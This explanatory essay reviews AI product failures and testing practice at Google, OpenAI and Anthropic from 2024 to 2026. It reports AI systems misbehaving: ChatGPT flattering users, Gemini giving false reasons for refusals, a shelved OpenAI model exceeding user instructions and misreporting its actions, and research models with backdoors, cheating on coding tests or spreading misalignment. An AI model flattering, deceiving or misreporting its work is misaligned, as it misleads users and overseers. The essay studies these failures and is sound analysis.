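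Users' reports were also confusing, because each fault produced different symptoms on different machines. Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) noted that outside commenters saw this as a challenge in itself. Privacy rules made the faults harder to reproduce by limiting which conversations engineers could read. Still, Anthropic credited users' detailed reports when it announced in *Model output quality* (2025) that it had found the first two bugs. It has since added a check for unexpected characters and said it would run evaluations continuously on the systems that serve the public.

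### Claude Code, 2026

Seven months later, Anthropic explained another decline, this time in Claude Code and two related products. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, attributes the decline to three changes to the products. The software that runs the models was working properly.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning Claude did before answering, because long waits made the program look frozen. Users preferred better answers, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. On 26 March it made another change, intended to save users money, that was meant to delete Claude's old reasoning only once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug deleted it again at every later turn, so Claude kept working but lost track of why. The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test and use by Anthropic's own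 staff. Two unrelated experiments helped hide it, and engineers needed more than a week to find the cause.

The remaining change was an instruction, added on 16 April, for Claude to keep most final responses to 100 words or fewer. Anthropic had tested it for weeks and seen no decline. Engineers later removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop, and they withdrew the instruction on 20 April. This case resembles Gemini's more than ChatGPT's, since the computers followed the instruction correctly and Anthropic had misjudged its effect.

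## What did the failures show about how AI companies test and release products?

Google reviewed Gemini's image tool several times before launching it, but users still discovered its main fault by making ordinary requests. Mowshowitz concluded that AI companies will keep making simple mistakes and that no safety plan should depend on their avoiding them. Google and OpenAI have both tightened their testing since then. A different kind of fault got past OpenAI's checks in 2025, but in September 2026 the company cancelled the release of a model because of its test results.

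### How Google checked the image tool

SiliconANGLE's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai calls inaccurate Gemini responses ‘unacceptable,’ promises fix* (2024) relays an account from Bloomberg's sources that Google added pictures of people only after multiple internal reviews, but did not test "all the ways that the feature might deliver unexpected results". No company can test every way a product might go wrong, so this alone shows little about Google's testing. The failed requests are more revealing because many were so plain.

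If one typical request in a hundred had triggered the fault, a tester who tried 300 would have had only about a 5% chance of missing it (0.99^300). The rate is invented, but it suggests that even a modest test would probably have turned up a female pope or a Black Viking. Either Google's testers didn't try such requests, or they saw the pictures and didn't report them as wrong.

Google co-founder Sergey Brin favored the first explanation. "We definitely messed up on the image generation," he said in a video, and he blamed "mostly" a lack of thorough testing (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *Sergey Brin, who ‘kind of came out of retirement’*). Yash Sheth, a former Google engineer, gave a reason to suspect the second. He told NPR that Google studies its products extensively before launch but tests them on its own employees, "folks who are in the same bubble" (WKYU, 2024). Sheth was describing Google's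 general practice and did not claim to know what happened with Gemini.

Google had foreseen at least one of the offensive pictures but blocked only the obvious word for it. According to the NPR transcript at LAist, Google blocked requests for Nazis, but a request for a German soldier of the 1940s could still get through.

Brin also said that Gemini had become "at least 80% better" within about a week, "of the test cases that we've covered". That qualification matters because the original fault lay outside the cases Google had covered, and a score on known cases can't measure how many faults remain elsewhere.

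The journalist Matt Yglesias pointed to the pressure on Google to ship its AI products, and Mowshowitz agreed. Google had released the first Gemini models as soon as they could compete with ChatGPT, then rushed out a paid version of the chatbot and announced Gemini 1.5 a week later. Mowshowitz thought this hurry should worry people more because Google used to be known for holding products back. Albergotti (2024), in *Google CEO calls AI tool’s controversial responses ‘completely unacceptable’*, also thought that competition had forced Google to speed up, but he considered the fault a fixable technical error. Neither Mowshowitz nor Albergotti had evidence that Google skipped a particular test to save time.

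### Mowshowitz's argument

Mowshowitz called the released model "obviously misaligned", meaning that it behaved in ways its developers or users did not want. He reasoned that if a cautious company's checks could miss behavior that users easily found with simple requests, the checks had failed at the most basic level, and there was little reason to trust them to catch subtler problems.

He then argued that mistakes like this are normal. Large companies do very stupid things, even when it costs them money, because they are in a hurry, internal politics gets in the way or nobody notices. He referred to a "Law of Earlier Failure", the idea that things go wrong sooner and in sillier ways than people plan for. A plan for controlling dangerous AI is therefore a bad plan if it works only when nobody makes a stupid mistake.

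The ChatGPT bug gave him a second example. He thought the cause might well be a typo or a wrong setting, but this didn't reassure him, because small errors have changed the course of history before. OpenAI needed hours to restore normal service even though ChatGPT wasn't working against the engineers. He thought a more capable AI that had gone wrong might try to stop them.

He considered both failures lucky because nobody was hurt, everyone could see what had happened, and the companies could repair the damage. He called the Gemini affair "the best kind of disaster" and warned that the next error might be worse in all three respects.

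The argument works well against plans that assume flawless execution, but it is much weaker evidence of how often serious mistakes will happen, because companies may take more care when more is at stake. Mowshowitz acknowledged that companies already prevent sexual images of children almost completely. He attributed this to the clear line around such images and to the fact that, so far, only human users are trying to get around the rules. He did not expect either condition to hold for future systems. The disagreement is therefore about whether the most dangerous uses of AI will be as easy to define as the most offensive images are.

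### Wong, Leahy and Simeon

Yishan Wong, a former chief executive of Reddit, made a similar argument in a thread that Mowshowitz discussed at length. Wong wrote that the affair was "not really about woke/DEI" and that people arguing about those things were missing a much bigger problem. Benzinga's *Google's Gemini Debacle Is Bigger Than 'Woke' Squabbles, Former Reddit CEO Says* summarized his comparison with Isaac Asimov's robot stories. Asimov's robots alarm people by seeming to malfunction, but turn out to be following their built-in laws. The people who wrote the laws had not foreseen all their consequences.

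Wong thought it reasonable for Google to want variety for a worldwide audience, and Tom's Guide reported his view that the historical pictures had probably surprised the company. If so, a developer with decent intentions had given a system a simple rule without knowing how the system would apply it, which is a larger problem than a company with bad politics.

The comparison is weak in one respect, because the consequences of the laws in Asimov's stories are hard to work out, whereas the pictures of popes were easy to predict. Gemini is better evidence that developers overlook foreseeable consequences than that rules have unforeseeable ones. That still supports Mowshowitz's point about stupid mistakes.

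Connor Leahy drew a more alarming lesson from ChatGPT's gibberish, writing sarcastically that it was "very reassuring" that an advanced AI system could go insane at random while "the developer has no idea why". But OpenAI had identified the problem within minutes of its first notice, so this was a poor example of a developer baffled by its own model. Simeon, another commentator Mowshowitz quoted, made a narrower point. He mocked the idea that a company could botch an update for hundreds of millions of users and still be sure of getting a dangerous AGI right the first time. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of the mental work people do.) His criticism still holds after the postmortem because it concerns OpenAI's care in releasing changes, whatever caused the bug.

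### Objections and replies

Some readers objected that the failures had nothing to do with alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. They considered Gemini's pictures a failure of "AI ethics", which deals with problems such as bias, and ChatGPT's gibberish an ordinary bug. Mowshowitz agreed that people wrongly lump AI ethics together with preventing AI from killing everyone, but he thought the affair mattered because it showed how companies direct and control their models, whatever the instructions are about. TIME published a different defense, arguing that ethical AI work was not to blame. The readers' objection is largely right about ChatGPT, since arithmetic errors on some graphics processors reveal nothing about a model's aims. The bug is still evidence about how OpenAI tested changes before releasing them.

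Others said that Google could easily fix Gemini. Mowshowitz replied that an easy solution doesn't help if nobody applies it, and Google had released the tool without one. He expected large improvements within days, and Google made some, but he also predicted that a complete fix would not look easy six months or a year later. His prediction was closer than that of Google's leaders. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's main AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, said in late February that pictures of people might return within a few weeks, but they took six months.

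Many critics believed Google had wanted these results, which would mean its control over the model had not failed. Mowshowitz doubted that the team had got what it wanted, even if it wanted something that Google's users and shareholders did not. He thought a deliberate choice would be no more reassuring than a mistake.

One commenter under his sequel argued that Google had been sensible to err toward caution. People would complain whatever Gemini did, and complaints about "wokeness" were safer for Google than complaints that its chatbot was prejudiced or gave dangerous advice. The commenter thought that only the second kind would make officials want to regulate, and that Google could quietly fix the rest in a couple of weeks. A cautious company may well reason this way, but the fix was slow, and President Trump later used the pictures to justify Executive Order 14319. Mowshowitz saw another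 risk, that users who find careful products useless will turn to companies that take no care at all.

### Would false explanations spread?

Gemini made false statements about why it refused requests. In his most ambitious claim, Mowshowitz argued that if a company rewards a model for misleading users in one area, the model will learn to mislead them in areas where the company doesn't want it to. He compared Gemini to the models in *Sleeper Agents*, a January 2024 paper in which Anthropic researchers trained models to misbehave when a particular trigger appeared. In his reading, those models also deceived people in ways unrelated to that training, for example by lying about the moon landing when told that lying would get them released.

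He argued that companies can't simply avoid teaching deception, because people constantly deceive each other in the text that models learn from, and the people who rate a model's answers reward some polite or comforting falsehoods. He took Gemini as a sign that companies would not even try. If the alleged copy of Gemini's instructions was real, the software also gave Gemini itself a false version of the user's request.

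Later research supports part of this. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) found that training a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior changed how it behaved in general. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write computer code with security holes and not mention them. The trained model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, including some about what it wished for, while the original model gave none.

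The same researchers also trained a model on insecure code that users had explicitly requested for a computer security class. That model did not misbehave in other areas. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar pattern later in 2025 with models that had learned to cheat on programming tests. Some went on to sabotage other work, but telling the models during training that cheating was acceptable largely prevented this. The spread of bad behavior seems to depend on whether the training presents the original behavior as wrongdoing.

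Gemini is a weak match for these experiments. They changed the models' weights, but much of Gemini's behavior may have come from written instructions, which leave the weights alone. If Google trained a separate model to rewrite requests, as Pirate Wires reported, any bad habit might have stayed in that model. It is also unclear whether Gemini's false explanations were lies in the ordinary sense, since chatbots often can't accurately report what they can do. Mowshowitz was right that a bad habit can spread, but nobody has shown that Gemini's image rules made it more deceptive on other subjects.

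He also worried that people who came to associate restrictions on AI with absurd pictures might oppose every restriction, including those meant to prevent deepfakes or a catastrophe. In February 2024 he had seen this mistake only once. Trump's order confirms the fear that "woke AI" would become a partisan cause, but its requirements for truthfulness and neutrality are not a general rejection of safety rules.

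### What Google changed

Pichai wrote to staff on the evening of 27 February 2024, promising "structural changes, updated product guidelines, improved launch processes, robust evals and red-teaming", along with technical recommendations. He did not say which check had failed or who would be responsible for it in future.

In April, Pichai announced the structural changes to staff in *Building for our AI future*. He moved the Responsible AI teams in Google's research division to Google DeepMind to bring them closer to the people building the models. Google had recently put its other responsibility teams into its central Trust and Safety group, which was investing more in AI testing. Pichai also said Google was standardizing its launch requirements for AI features and spending more on red-teaming and broader evaluations. These would check whether answers were accurate and responsive to what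 users had asked for, which is where Gemini's pictures had failed.

This was a sensible response, though outsiders can't tell how strict the new requirements were. Pichai presented the whole reorganization as a way to "improve velocity and execution", and speed was part of what Yglesias and Mowshowitz had blamed.

On 28 August, just over six months after the pause, Google announced that it would start restoring pictures of people, according to Axios' *Google updates Gemini's AI image creator and resumes generating people* (2024). This time Google released the feature in stages, starting with paying subscribers and business customers, and only in English, according to its *New in Gemini*. Gemini now used Imagen 3, and Google said it had improved its evaluation sets and run red-teaming exercises. Google still barred photorealistic pictures of identifiable people, any pictures of minors, and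 excessively gory, violent or sexual scenes. It also warned that not every picture would be perfect.

A limited release lets a company find faults while fewer people are affected, but it doesn't guarantee a good balance between accuracy and variety. In tests by Friedrich and colleagues, Imagen 3 by itself still showed too little variety, the older problem that Google had set out to correct in Gemini.

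### ChatGPT's flattery, April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI knew something was wrong, and that night it changed the chatbot's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

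OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the testing in unusual detail. (Sycophancy is researchers' term for a model telling people what they want to hear.) OpenAI had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One of them rewarded the model during training for answers like those users had given a thumbs-up. Together, the changes seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

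| Check before the launch | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated evaluations of skills and behavior | Generally looked good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some testers felt that the behavior was slightly off |
| Specific evaluation for sycophancy | None existed |

OpenAI went with the good scores over the testers' vague unease, and later called this "the wrong call". The trial with users was a particularly poor check for flattery. People tend to like hearing that they are right, so flattery could raise the score that was supposed to reveal it.

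Google's testers may never have tried the requests that broke Gemini, but some of OpenAI's testers noticed something and the company launched the update anyway. More testing would not have helped unless OpenAI had been willing to act on a warning it couldn't quantify. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and its published rules for the model discouraged it, but nobody had turned that rule into a test that could stop a launch.

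At the time, the safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI used its tests for deception and made-up facts mainly to track progress. After the rollback, it promised to treat such behavior as a reason to stop a launch, even when the evidence relied on judgment and the user trials looked good. It also promised to evaluate models for sycophancy and said it might let volunteers try some updates early.

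The software developer Simon Willison had criticized OpenAI's first explanation as thin. Willison (2025) was delighted with the longer one and compared it to a good postmortem of a service outage, though the fault was in an AI's personality. The longer explanation was also much better than OpenAI's account of the gibberish bug.

### Releases in 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that a coming model, Astra, had "critical" hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI had expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Its *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that Astra could find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each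 step. OpenAI said it had significantly strengthened protections against harmful use.

Less than four weeks later, OpenAI cancelled the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The Wall Street Journal broke the news on 28 September, and CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) cited its report that researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. The model could go beyond a user's instructions and then fail to accurately report what it had done, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026). OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026).

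OpenAI released a model that was very good at hacking and held back one that was unreliable. This is reasonable because a company can build protections around an ability it knows about, but a model that misreports its own actions makes it harder to know what to protect against.

The cancellation is the best evidence that practice has improved since 2024. OpenAI found the fault before the public did and gave up a planned release, as it had promised to do after the flattery update. But this is a single case, and the fault was fairly conspicuous, so it doesn't show how many less obvious faults OpenAI's tests miss. In the same year, Anthropic released changes that made Claude Code worse, after its own checks had found nothing wrong. In all these cases, the company that wanted to release the product also ran the tests and judged the results. That began to change in late 2026, when Anthropic gave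 six staff of the nonprofit evaluator METR access much like that of its own employees, and OpenAI agreed to let four outside groups, including METR, assess its work from inside.
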